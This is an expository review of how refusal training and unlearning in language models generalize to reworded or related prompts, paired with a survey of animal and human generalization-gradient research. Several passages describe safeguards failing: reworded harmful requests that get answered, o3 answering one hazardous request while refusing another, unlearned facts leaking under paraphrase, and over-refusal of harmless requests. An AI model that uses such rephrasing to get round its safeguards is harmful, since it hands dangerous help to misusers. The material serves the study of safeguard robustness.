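# How Far Suppression of a Model Behavior Spreads to Related Inputs

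## Refusal training, unlearning and the question of spread

In work on language models, suppression means any training that makes a model less likely to give a certain kind of answer, whether or not the underlying knowledge goes away. Developers use it for two main purposes. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as a private person's records or a copyrighted book. In both cases, the developer trains on a limited set of examples, but users can phrase the same request in countless other ways and ask about countless related subjects. How the model responds to most requests therefore depends on how far the effect of those examples spreads.

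### How training on one prompt reaches others

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses an enormous body of text and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples that developers choose to shape its behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the reply the developer wants, and training raises the probability of that reply, token by token.

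The adjusting happens by gradient descent, which Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, sets out from first principles. A number called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the wanted reply. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in weight space along which the loss would climb fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

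$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta L(x, y)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, η for a small step size, x for the prompt and y for the wanted reply. The update also changes the answers to other prompts, because the same weights produce them. Some of those answers change a lot, but most hardly change at all. Ren illustrates this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a "4", with a step size large enough to make the effect visible, raised the probability of the answer "4" for that image and for a similar-looking image of a "9", but left the answer for a "0" almost unchanged.

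A language model does not store each fact in a separate place. Interviewed in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), Shi Zenglin, a professor at Hefei University of Technology, contrasted models with databases. Deleting a stored chat removes the record, but if a model has already trained on that chat, the link between a person and their birthday remains in its parameters and can appear in a new conversation. Some of those parameters may also support abilities that the developer wants to keep.

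### Refusal training

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary prompts paired with helpful replies. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 refusals. Citing a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues, they write that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts. Developers rely on refusals spreading to harmful prompts outside the training set, because a model that refused only the harmful prompts it was trained on would be useless as a safeguard.

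Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \alpha \sum \ell(\text{harmful prompt, refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum \ell(\text{benign prompt, helpful reply})$$

A larger α makes the model harder to misuse and usually less willing to help. The sum covers only the training prompts, so the developer controls behavior elsewhere only through the choice of examples. One harmful prompt from Xue and colleagues' training data asks for step-by-step help with breaking into an office's locked filing cabinet and stealing sensitive documents. Training pairs the refusal with the criminal aim, but also with the filing cabinet, the documents, the office and the request for steps, and nothing in that one example separates the aim from the words around it.

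Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways to train refusal: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference optimization, which trains on comparisons between better and worse replies. Across three models, both the training method and the data affected how the model computed a refusal internally. A result about how far suppression spreads under one method may therefore not hold for another.

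Some developers have also moved away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a training scheme that rewards the most helpful reply a safety policy allows. The company used it for GPT-5. A model trained this way may give general information but withhold operational detail, so suppression becomes a matter of degree and is harder to score than whether the model refused.

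### Unlearning

Unlearning divides data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) credits the idea to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 asked for a model that behaves as though it had never seen the forget set. Exact unlearning discards the model and trains a new one on the retain set alone. Approximate unlearning modifies the existing model and tries to get close to the retrained one with a fraction of the compute.

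Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the approximate version a general form. Let $\Theta'$ be the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, both random, because training involves chance. Unlearning succeeds if

$$\text{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution over possible models, Dist is some measure of the distance between two distributions and τ is a tolerance. Researchers may measure the distance in the weights or in the answers, but the retrained model is always the reference.

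Under this standard, the right amount of spread is whatever retraining would have produced, which need not be zero. If the forget set taught the model a general skill, such as mathematical reasoning, unlearning should remove some of that skill too. If the retain set also contains a fact from the forget set, perhaps in another document, the retrained model will still learn it, so the unlearned model should retain it.

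Almost nobody can afford the retraining for large models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference in such cases, and adopts the working goal that the model should stop reproducing the content of the forget set and preserve everything else. Yoon and colleagues object that this is a different goal. They would reserve "unlearning" for the retraining standard and use words like "suppression" or "editing" for the rest. They are surely right where legal claims about deletion are concerned, since a model that only stops outputting a record is still influenced by it. The broader usage has persisted, however, and many experiments on forgotten facts have no retrained model to compare with.

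Most unlearning methods minimize a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, an objective much like the one for refusal training. Some lower the probability of the old answer. Others train the model to reply "I don't know", which makes unlearning hard to distinguish from refusal training. Shi's method begins that way, and he told 王 that such a reply may show only that the model has learned to decline.

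Refusal training still teaches a model a new response and leaves the knowledge in place, whereas unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which studies models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining text, argues that a model with no knowledge of bomb-making will probably be of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a question. Such a model would be unable to help whatever the wording or language of the question, so its training would not need to spread from one to another. When an unlearned model reveals the targeted fact in response to a paraphrased question, the most likely explanation is that unlearning never removed it.

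### Changes of form and changes of content

Suppression should spread to any prompt that asks for the same thing as the training prompt, even if the wording, script, language or format is different. It should not affect prompts that ask for something else, however similar they look.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) make a related distinction by describing a prompt as the sum of two signals, its semantic intent and its surface wording. They offer this as a way of thinking about prompts and don't claim that a network stores the two signals separately. Their example compares a question about how to blow up a house with one about how to blow up a balloon, which share every word but the last. Someone could ask the same question about the house in French, using almost none of the original words.

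The two kinds of change and the two kinds of training combine to give four cases. The filing-cabinet request can serve as the example for refusal, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as the example for unlearning. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) picked 25 facts about the disaster for a model to forget, including that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

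| | Change of form: suppression should persist | Change of content: suppression should stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlearning** the time of Challenger's breakup | The same question in French, or one that asks how long the flight of the January 1986 disaster lasted | The year of Challenger's first flight; the loss of the shuttle Columbia; the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor |
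| **Refusing** to help with breaking into a filing cabinet | The same request in Spanish, or in a paraphrase that never mentions breaking in | How to open an office filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely |

The right-hand column includes several kinds of similarity. Challenger's first flight is close in meaning to the disaster, while Challenger Deep shares only the name. Peleg and colleagues also ask how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 meters, which shares only its sentence pattern with a forget question. For refusals, Xue and colleagues had a model rewrite the harmless filing-cabinet request three times, moving further from the original each time, until only a question about safely obtaining documents from an office remained. All the versions are meant to be equally harmless, so any fall in refusals along the series would reflect only distance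 from the original.

It is not always clear whether two prompts differ in form or in content. Peleg and colleagues include reverse questions, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A reverse question has a different answer but relies on the same fact. For unlearning, it makes sense to count this as a change of form, because the fact is what the model should lose. Yoon and colleagues raise the harder case of whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. The same problem arises with refusal. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had undergone refusal training, two prompts that asked for the same hazardous technical details. It answered one in full and refused the other, whose phrasing sounded more suspicious. Only the form changed if the information requested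 is what matters, and o3 should then have refused both, but the content also changed if it includes what the phrasing suggests about the user's purpose. Measurement can't settle which prompts count as the same request, so someone has to decide, and for refusal the developer does so through its policy.

Suppression can spread too little or too much. When it spreads too little, a model may still produce an unlearned fact if the question is rephrased, which Peleg and colleagues call under-forgetting, or answer a harmful request once the user rewords it. When it spreads too much, unlearning removes knowledge that retraining without the forget set would have preserved (collateral forgetting), and refusal training makes the model refuse harmless requests, usually ones that resemble harmful requests (over-refusal).

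A test that checks only whether a model withholds information can reward suppression that spreads too far. Shi's team applied an existing unlearning method to a model that handles images as well as text. When they asked it which city a certain person lived in, it repeated a single word. It produced the same word when asked for the color of a person's hair in a photograph. That model would score very well on a test that counts only leaked private details.

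One of Peleg and colleagues' results suggests that suppression can be too narrow and too wide in the same model, so a developer could not fix both failures just by widening or narrowing it. They trained a small Llama model to forget the disaster with negative preference optimization, which lowers the probability of the old answers, using only direct questions on the forget side. The share of facts the model revealed fell from 92% to 16% when it was asked directly, but only from 100% to 92% when it was asked in reverse. Meanwhile, its accuracy on other facts about the shuttle itself fell from 44% to 16%. The exact figures matter less than the pattern, because each of the 25 facts moves the forget score by four points, and adding reverse questions to the training stopped the model from revealing the facts when asked in reverse.

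Psychologists describe the spread of learning with the generalization gradient, a curve of response strength against distance from the trained stimulus. Such a curve needs a single scale of distance. The Llama result is hard to fit to any scale that puts a reverse question about the breakup closer to the training prompts than a question about the shuttle's first flight. A better measure of distance might restore a single curve. Or refusal and unlearning might each need separate curves for changes of form, where the curve should stay flat, and changes of content, where it should drop steeply. Experiments would have to test whether either description fits what models do.

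## How psychologists measure generalization

Most of what psychologists know about the generalization gradient comes from experiments in which researchers reward an animal for responding to a single stimulus. They then present others that differ from it along a physical scale, such as the wavelength of a light or the pitch of a tone, and count the responses to each.

### Pigeons and colored lights

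Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish ran the best-known version in 1956. Crowley (1977), in *Stimulus control of lever-holding responses by rats along a light intensity dimension*, describes their method. Pigeons pecked for food at a small disc lit from behind with light of a single wavelength, for example 550 nanometers (a yellowish green). A peck earned food only after an unpredictable interval had passed since the last reward. Birds on such a schedule peck steadily and keep pecking long after the food stops. In the test, Guttman and Kalish gave no food and showed each bird a range of colors repeatedly in random order. The birds pecked long enough for each to yield a full curve.

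The birds pecked fastest at the training wavelength and more slowly the further a test color lay from it. The summary line of Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination*, an article by Guttman and Kalish from 1958, has the rate falling "in proportion to the difference in wavelength". Taken literally, that would give a tent with straight sides. Psychologists usually draw a bell instead, with the formula

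$$r(x) = h \exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

where r(x) is the response rate to stimulus x and c is the location of the peak. The height h is the response rate at the peak. The width is the range of stimuli over which responding stays above some chosen share of the peak. For a share of one half, it is about 2.35 times w, so a curve with w = 15 nanometers is about 35 nanometers wide. The slope is the amount by which responding changes per unit of distance. *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* treats a steep slope as the mark of an animal that clearly separates targets from everything else. But slope also depends on height. A bird that pecks half as often at every color has a slope half as steep and exactly the same width, so comparisons between animals usually make more sense after dividing each rate by the peak rate.

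The best width depends on the task. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* (Moser, Bizo and Brown, 2019) gives the example of a dog that searches for cocaine. The dog has to respond to cocaine with unfamiliar impurities, but it should ignore snapdragons, whose flowers give off methyl benzoate, the main odor compound of cocaine. A dog whose curve is too narrow misses drugs, and one whose curve is too wide raises false alarms.

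The height of the curve at a given point can also be misleading, because it is an average. Crowley describes a 1963 experiment in which Donald Blough timed the gaps between pecks. At unfamiliar colors, the pigeons mostly kept to their usual tempo but took more long pauses. In 1972, Wildemann and Holland taught pigeons to peck a different zone of a panel for each of several tones, then played tones that fell in between. The birds pecked the nearest zones they already knew, sometimes one and sometimes the other, rather than the zones in between. A point halfway down the curve may therefore come from an animal that responds fully about half of the time or from one that responds more weakly every time.

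### Contrast and peak shift

The width of the curve depends on training as well as on the senses. In a 1960 experiment by Jenkins and Harrison, pigeons got food for pecking during a 1000-hertz tone and none during silence. *Searching for nothing* recounts that the birds later responded at a high rate to tones near 1000 hertz and less as the difference grew. Ghirlanda and Enquist report in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that tones far from 1000 hertz drew no significantly greater response than silence did. Other pigeons heard the tone throughout training, and they later pecked at about the same rate whatever the frequency. Presumably these birds could hear the differences just as well, but nothing in their training had connected the tone with food. A flat gradient can therefore mean that an animal perceives a feature but has not learned to use it.

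An unrewarded stimulus can shift the peak of the response curve if it lies on the same scale as the rewarded one. Silence has no frequency, so it cannot shift a curve for tones higher or lower. Hanson showed the effect in 1959 by rewarding pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometer light and giving each of four groups a different unrewarded light, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometers. The birds' strongest response moved to shorter wavelengths, away from the unrewarded light, and it moved further when the two training lights were closer together. Birds trained with the unrewarded light at 555 nanometers pecked fastest at about 540, a wavelength for which they had never been rewarded. Psychologists call this peak shift.

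Kenneth Spence had already proposed an explanation in 1937. In his account, reward builds a tendency to respond, which spreads to similar stimuli in a bell-shaped excitatory gradient. Non-reward builds a tendency to withhold the response, which spreads in an inhibitory gradient. The animal's behavior follows the excitatory gradient minus the inhibitory one. In an invented example, the excitatory curve peaks at a height of 100 at 550 nanometers and the inhibitory curve at a height of 60 at 560 nanometers, with w = 15 for both.

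| Wavelength (nm) | 520 | 530 | 540 | 550 | 560 | 570 | 580 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 14 | 41 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 41 | 14 |
| Inhibition | 2 | 8 | 25 | 48 | 60 | 48 | 25 |
| Net tendency to respond | 12 | 33 | 55 | 52 | 20 | −7 | −11 |

Moving from 550 to 540 reduces excitation by 20 points but inhibition by 23, so the net response is stronger at 540. If the unrewarded light is at 590 instead, inhibition reduces the response at 550 by less than 2 points, and the peak stays where it was.

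The bottom row also has its lowest value at 580 rather than at the unrewarded 560. Pigeons can't peck fewer than zero times, which normally hides this dip. In 1965, Guttman made the dip easier to detect by first rewarding pecks at 19 wavelengths from 510 to 600 nanometers, which raised responding across the whole range. He then rewarded only one of two lights, 550 or 560 nanometers. Ghirlanda and Enquist interpreted his results as showing that the low point clearly shifted past the unrewarded light, although some of the rates were still close to zero.

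Spence's account also implies that when unrewarded stimuli lie on both sides of the rewarded one, their effects should cancel out and the peak should stay in place. *When time matters* reports experiments with this design, and the peak did not shift. This is only modest evidence for Spence's account, because an explanation based on rules predicts the same result. A learner could not form a rule such as "the greener one is right" with unrewarded stimuli on both sides.

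Other findings fit the subtraction less well. If an animal gets food at two wavelengths 10 nanometers apart, adding two curves like the one in the table would nearly double the response midway between them. Kalish and Guttman found a single peak there, but only a slight increase. In a study of sound intensity, Huff and colleagues trained rats with noise at 78 and 87 decibels and rewarded responses to only one level. Responding rose from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one, whichever was louder, and tended to keep rising beyond it, a pattern that adding bell-shaped curves cannot produce.

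Ghirlanda and Enquist therefore drop the assumption that each experience leaves a bell-shaped curve. They describe a stimulus s as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor cell in the eye or ear, and measure the overlap of two stimuli by multiplying the numbers cell by cell and adding up the products. The overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus the overlap with the unrewarded one then ranks all other stimuli by how strongly the animal should respond:

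$$D(s) = s \cdot s^{+} - s \cdot s^{-}$$

A cell that responds best to one wavelength and less to nearby ones produces a bell-shaped gradient, and a cell whose activity increases with loudness produces a rising one. The model derives the gradient's shape from physiology, which is an advantage over Spence's. But receptor overlap does not explain generalization between lines at different angles. Such lines overlap on the retina only near their center, yet pigeons produce the same sort of gradient for tilt as for color.

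### Shepard's law

Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 to measure distance as the learner perceives it. Equal steps in nanometers need not look equally large to a pigeon, so a gradient plotted against wavelength mixes how the bird sees colors with how it generalizes. Once Shepard had replotted gradients against psychological distance d, many different species and kinds of stimuli seemed to follow the same curve:

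$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

Here g(d) is the probability that a response to one stimulus extends to another at distance d, and k sets how fast g falls with distance. To explain this shape, Shepard gave the example of a bird that has eaten one earthworm and comes across another that looks slightly different. The worms that are good to eat take up some region of the bird's psychological space, and the bird has to guess whether the new worm lies inside it.

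With only one dimension, the region is an interval of some length s. It contains the first worm, but the bird does not know where it begins or ends. If every position that includes the first worm is equally likely, the chance that the interval also reaches a worm at distance d is (s − d)/s when s is larger than d, and zero otherwise. An interval 20 units long, for instance, has an even chance of reaching a worm 10 units away. The length is unknown too, so an ideal learner averages over all possible lengths and weights each by its probability p(s):

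$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty p(s)\,\frac{s-d}{s}\,ds$$

Now suppose that p(s) = m²s·exp(−ms). Under this distribution very short and very long intervals are both unlikely, and the average length is 2/m. The s in the denominator cancels, and substituting t = s − d gives

$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty m^2 (s-d)\,e^{-ms}\,ds = e^{-md}\int_0^\infty m^2\, t\, e^{-mt}\,dt = e^{-md}$$

because the last integral equals one. This is Shepard's law with k = m. If the regions are 20 units long on average, then m = 0.1, and generalization falls to 37% at a distance of 10 units and to 14% at 20. A learner who expects wide regions should generalize widely.

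The exact exponential depends on that choice of p(s), but for any p(s) the curve cannot get steeper with distance, because the second derivative of the general formula is p(d)/d, which is never negative. The curve tends to drop fastest next to the trained stimulus and level off further away. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) reports that Shepard tried a variety of assumptions and typically got a curve close to exponential.

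To test the law, Shepard needed psychological distances, which he recovered from mistakes. Suppose that people learn to name a set of Morse code signals, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that they give signal i the name of signal j. Their similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{p_{ii}\,p_{jj}}}$$

If people mistake A for B 20% of the time and B for A 10% of the time, and name A and B correctly 70% and 80% of the time, the similarity is about 0.19. Multidimensional scaling then represents each signal as a point in a space and moves the points until the most similar pairs are closest together. The version Shepard used assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, so he could plot similarity against distance to see the shape of the curve. He found the exponential shape for geometric forms, speech sounds and Morse signals in people, and for colors in both people and pigeons.

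Ghirlanda and Enquist object that such a space is built from the behavior it describes, whereas they want to predict responses from the stimulus. The space also may not capture generalization that is stronger in one direction than the other, because distance is the same in both directions. Moser and colleagues report that dogs trained on cocaine respond to methyl benzoate alone, and they warn that training on a single component may not prepare a dog for the full mixture. When 15 dogs learned the smell of pure ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of homemade explosives, they responded correctly to only 67% to 73% of realistic materials containing it. These results suggest an asymmetry but don't test it cleanly, because the cocaine and explosives studies used different substances and different dogs. Shepard's formula would hide such an asymmetry because it combines the errors in the two directions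 into one number.

The shape of the curve is in dispute too. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed the animal evidence in *A century of generalization* and concluded that bell-shaped curves fit better than exponentials, except where stimuli differ in intensity. The two curves differ most at the trained stimulus, where a bell has a rounded top and an exponential comes to a point. The underlying curve could still be exponential even where a bell fits the data better. Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026) mention in *Is Generalization General?* that adding noise to an exponential produces something like a bell. An animal that sometimes mistakes a nearby stimulus for the trained one would have a rounded peak even if it followed Shepard's law exactly, so the law applies most directly to stimuli the animal can tell apart.

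### A test with photographs

Shepard's evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables, and 605,019 human judgments. Of these judgments, 214,200 came from an earlier study in which people rated how similar two pictures were. For the other 390,819, which measured generalization, they asked 2,406 people in the United States how likely it was that the animal in one picture had a certain enzyme if the animal in the other had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could draw on knowledge of biology.

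They placed the pictures in a four-dimensional space by multidimensional scaling and compared four curves. For the similarity ratings, the exponential fit clearly better than a straight line, explaining 85% of the variance for animals against 78%, and 58% for fruits against 44%. A far more flexible curve fit hardly better than the exponential. The generalization judgments bear more directly on the law, but the curves differed less in how well they fit them. The exponential explained 52% of the variance in these judgments for animals, 32% for fruits and 20% for vegetables, only about two percentage points more than a straight line in each case. Much of the remaining variance was noise, since each pair of pictures had only about nine ratings.

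These results support the claim that generalization falls steeply at first and then levels off. They are much weaker evidence that the curve is exponential, because a quadratic curve bent in the same direction fit almost as well. The fitted exponential also had an extra constant, so it did not have to fall to zero as Shepard's does. Similarity does not always predict generalization well, since judgments of the two correlated at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables.

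### Learning from several examples

Shepard's derivation starts from a single example. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it in 2001 to learners who have seen several, and Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, set out the result. The learner considers many hypotheses about which things share a property. The probability that a new item y has it, given an example x, is the total probability of the hypotheses that include y:

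$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \sum_{h \ni y} \Pr(h \mid x)$$

Here h is a hypothesis about the true set of things with the property, and the sum runs over every h that contains y. If examples come at random from the true set, then under a hypothesis that covers |h| things, each of them has a probability of 1/|h|, and n independent examples have a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ. Smaller sets therefore become more probable relative to larger ones as consistent examples accumulate, which is called the size principle.

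Suppose a property belongs either to all 100 dog breeds on a list or only to the 10 sheepdog breeds among them, and both hypotheses start out equally likely. After one example, a collie, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of sheepdogs, so a poodle has a 9% chance of sharing the property. After three sheepdog examples, the odds are 1,000 to 1 and the poodle's chance is 0.1%. But if one of the three examples is a poodle, that rules out the sheepdog hypothesis, and the property extends to all 100 breeds. More examples narrow generalization when they resemble each other, but a single very different one can widen it.

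Training results with dogs fit this pattern. Moser and colleagues report that repeated training on one odor tends to narrow the generalization gradient in species other than dogs, and that variety helps dogs with unfamiliar mixtures. In one comparison they cite, which involved only five dogs, those that had learned ten herb mixtures containing chamomile detected it in new mixtures better than those that had learned chamomile alone.

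Peterson and Griffiths tested the principle in people's judgments of similarity. They treated each feature, such as having wings, as a hypothesis about which things belong together, and estimated how much weight each shared feature carried. The principle predicts that features fewer things have will carry more weight. Across 15 categories of words, the average correlation between a feature's size (how many things have it) and its weight was −0.43. For five sets of photographs, with features taken from an image-recognition network, it was about −0.42. These correlations are negative, as predicted, but moderate, and Peterson and Griffiths could not identify why their strength varied between data sets.

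More examples don't always narrow generalization. In a 2019 experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, Hendrickson and colleagues gave people either 4 or 12 examples of a category. The larger number narrowed generalization when people learned only that category, but broadened it when they learned a second category alongside it. The broadening fits a rival theory by Robert Nosofsky, in which people store every example and compare new items with all of them, so each extra example is one more thing a new item can resemble. Neither theory alone accounts for both results.

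### Generalization by rule

People can also learn a relation between stimuli and apply it to stimuli well beyond those they have seen. Someone who learns to choose the darker of two grays may choose black with more confidence than the gray from training. Responding then keeps rising toward the end of the scale, often leveling off to form an S-shaped curve, whereas generalization based on similarity would produce a bell-shaped one.

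Lee and colleagues found both shapes when they tested whether people generalize in the same way about outcomes and categories. Participants saw gray squares described as minerals. Some learned that one shade led to an invented outcome called "Agog" and the other did not. Others learned that one shade belonged to a category called "Agog". After seeing each of the two shades 12 times, everyone judged eight shades from light to dark.

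How the experimenters asked the question strongly affected the curves. In the first experiment, with 277 people, asking about Agog alone produced bell-shaped curves about 20 percentage points more often than asking about Agog versus the alternative. Yes-or-no answers produced steeper curves than ratings. Of the 265 people whose curves a statistical model could classify with confidence, only 34 had bell-shaped ones. The black-to-white scale may partly explain why there were so few, because such obvious opposites encourage people to use a rule.

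The kind of learning made less difference. In a second experiment with 245 people, those who had learned categories had steeper curves than those who had learned outcomes, and their ratings for "not Agog" nearly mirrored their ratings for "Agog". Those who had learned outcomes did not treat the absence of an outcome as its simple opposite. Lee and colleagues suggest that people expect categories to exclude each other but think of outcomes as independent, and they conclude that one process of generalization underlies both tasks. That seems plausible, but the first experiment gave only weak statistical evidence that the curves had the same shape. Lee and colleagues also plotted responses against the physical grays rather than psychological distances, so the study provides little evidence about whether the curve is exponential.

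A mixture of bell-shaped and rising curves can look like peak shift when researchers average over people. Suppose half of a group follows similarity and responds at 100 to the trained stimulus, 95 to a slightly more extreme one and 20 to a very extreme one. The other half follows a rule and responds at 90, 100 and 100. The averages are 95, 97.5 and 60. The average curve peaks past the trained stimulus and then falls, although no single person's curve does both.

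Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, tried to stop people from using a rule after they had learned it. Participants sorted pictures of nine colored circles by artist. One artist used slightly bluer and larger circles, for example, and the other slightly greener and smaller ones. Instructions directed each person's attention to either color or size. In the test, which included far more extreme pictures, one group could use its rule on every trial and the other on only half of them. Lee and Livesey analyzed the results of 184 people.

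In the group whose rule always worked, accuracy rose toward the most extreme pictures. In the other group, it rose at first and then fell, even though the comparison used only trials on which the rule applied. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence for a true peak shift is weak, but the two groups' curves differed in shape. In a later analysis of trial order, people in the second group tended to follow the rule or similarity depending on whether the rule had worked on the previous trial, so they had apparently learned both.

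Lee and Livesey also asked participants to rate how typical each picture was of the chosen artist's work. Ratings fell as the pictures became more extreme, and they fell more steeply in the group whose rule always worked. That group sorted the most extreme pictures most accurately but rated them least like the pictures they had seen in training.

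## How learned suppression generalizes in animals and people

A suppressed model learns to withhold an answer, so it more closely resembles animals that learn not to respond than Guttman and Kalish's pigeons, which learned to peck. The relevant curve is therefore the inhibitory gradient.

### Measuring the absence of a response

If a pigeon never pecks at a green light, it may have learned that pecking at green is never rewarded, or it may never have had a reason to peck at green. To measure a gradient of suppression, an experimenter therefore has to give the animal an equally strong reason to respond at every point on the scale. Rewarding one color and not another doesn't keep the reason equally strong, because moving away from the unrewarded color also changes the distance to the rewarded one.

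Jenkins and Harrison (1962), in *Generalization Gradients of Inhibition Following Auditory Discrimination Learning*, avoided this problem by choosing a rewarded stimulus that has no place on the pitch scale. Their pigeons earned food by pecking during white noise (a hiss containing all audible frequencies) or during silence, and earned nothing during a pure tone. Every tone is about equally unlike a hiss, so the tendency to peck that carries over from the hiss should be the same at every pitch. Any difference between tones must come from the unrewarded tone. Pitch did affect how strongly a tone suppressed pecking, but the gradients of suppression across pitch were "broad and shallow in slope".

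Honig and three colleagues used lines instead of tones in 1963. Some of their pigeons got food for pecking at a blank disc and nothing for pecking at a disc with a vertical line, while others had the opposite training. Pecking at tilted lines therefore measured how far suppression spread in the first group and how far excitation spread in the second. *Conditioned Inhibition in an Operant Discrimination as a Function of Component Duration* (Young, 1977) recounts that the inhibitory gradient was U-shaped, with the first group pecking least when the line was near vertical and more as it tilted away.

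A bird that has nearly stopped pecking reveals little about how suppression spreads. Richards (1978), in *Inhibitory control by one stimulus after an increase in the frequency*, avoided this problem by never withdrawing the food. His pigeons first earned food about every five minutes from both a blank disc and a disc with a vertical line. Food from the blank disc then came every 30 seconds for six birds and every minute for six others, while the rate for the line stayed the same. In a test with tilted lines, all six birds in the 30-second group pecked least at or near the vertical, but only two of the five birds that completed the test in the one-minute group did. A stimulus can therefore become inhibitory even if it provides food as often as before, when the alternative starts to provide it much more often.

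Hearst, Besley and Farthing had objected in 1970 that a pigeon might look only at the part of the disc where the vertical line had been. A tilted line leaves some of that part blank, so the bird could mistake the disc for the rewarded blank one. Richards replied that, if so, every bird that pecks more at the blank disc than at the line should produce a U-shaped gradient, and two of four such birds in his one-minute group did not. Four birds are limited evidence, but the objection has no obvious equivalent for tones.

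### Broader or narrower than excitation

Jenkins and Harrison's inhibitory gradients were much flatter than the excitatory one from their 1960 experiment. In *Stimulus Control and Performance*, Staddon predicts that inhibitory gradients will generally be flatter. He argues that a hungry animal always has other things to do, and that a signal that no food is coming frees time for these activities, which then displace pecking. If the signal suppresses pecking only in this indirect way, a small change in the signal should have little effect on pecking.

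Ants gave the opposite result. Perez, Nowotny and colleagues (2016), in *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, used four odors from one chemical series, with chains of six to nine carbon atoms. Some ants got sugar with one of the odors. Others also got bitter quinine with a second odor, two carbons away from the first. After six pairings of each kind, the researchers recorded how many ants extended their mouthparts to each odor. They assumed that an ant responds if the sugar odor excites it and the quinine odor does not inhibit it, and that these two events are independent:

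$$P(x) = E(x)\,\bigl(1 - I(x)\bigr)$$

Here P(x) is the probability of a response to odor x. E and I are bell-shaped curves centered on the sugar odor and the quinine odor, respectively, and both peak at 1. The best-fitting spread of the curve, w, was between 1.61 and 1.74 carbons for excitation and between 0.73 and 1.49 for inhibition. Inhibition was narrower in all four pairs of odors.

In one pair of odors, octanal (eight carbons) came with sugar and hexanal (six carbons) with quinine. The fitted curves give E = 1 and I = 0.41 for octanal, which predicts that 59% of ants will respond. For heptanal (seven carbons), E is 0.84 and I is 0.80, and the predicted response falls to 17%. For nonanal (nine carbons), E is also 0.84 but I is only 0.13, so the predicted response rises to 73%. The curves therefore predict a peak shift away from the quinine odor, although the ants actually responded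 similarly to octanal and nonanal.

Perez and colleagues inferred the inhibitory curve from eight percentages per pair of odors, assuming that both curves were bell-shaped, and did not measure it directly. If the quinine trials also made it harder for ants to learn about the sugar odor, the model would include that loss in its estimate of inhibition and make the inhibitory curve look too wide, but this error would not explain the result. Perez and colleagues add that a harsher punishment or more punished trials might have made inhibition broader than excitation.

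The pigeon and ant findings conflict less than they seem to. The pigeons' shallow slopes may reflect weak suppression rather than suppression that spread widely. The pigeons also only missed out on food, whereas the ants tasted something bitter.

The training schedule also affects how suppression generalizes. In a 1969 experiment by Weisman and Palmer, whose abstract the Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, some pigeons were rewarded for responding to a green disc but not to a green disc with a vertical line. When the line was later tilted, their responses formed a shallow U-shaped gradient, lowest at vertical and rising with the tilt. Other pigeons had all their unrewarded trials with the line grouped together, and their gradients were flat. To learn where to stop responding, the pigeons apparently needed a contrast with a similar stimulus that was still rewarded.

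Pigeons have trouble learning some contrasts. Staddon describes experiments by Jenkins and Sainsbury in which the rewarded and unrewarded displays differed by a single shape. When the extra shape was on the rewarded display, the birds soon pecked only at that display. When it was on the unrewarded display, they kept pecking at both, because the displays otherwise matched and the tendency to peck carried over strongly. Pigeons do learn such problems when the two displays alternate for about a minute each.

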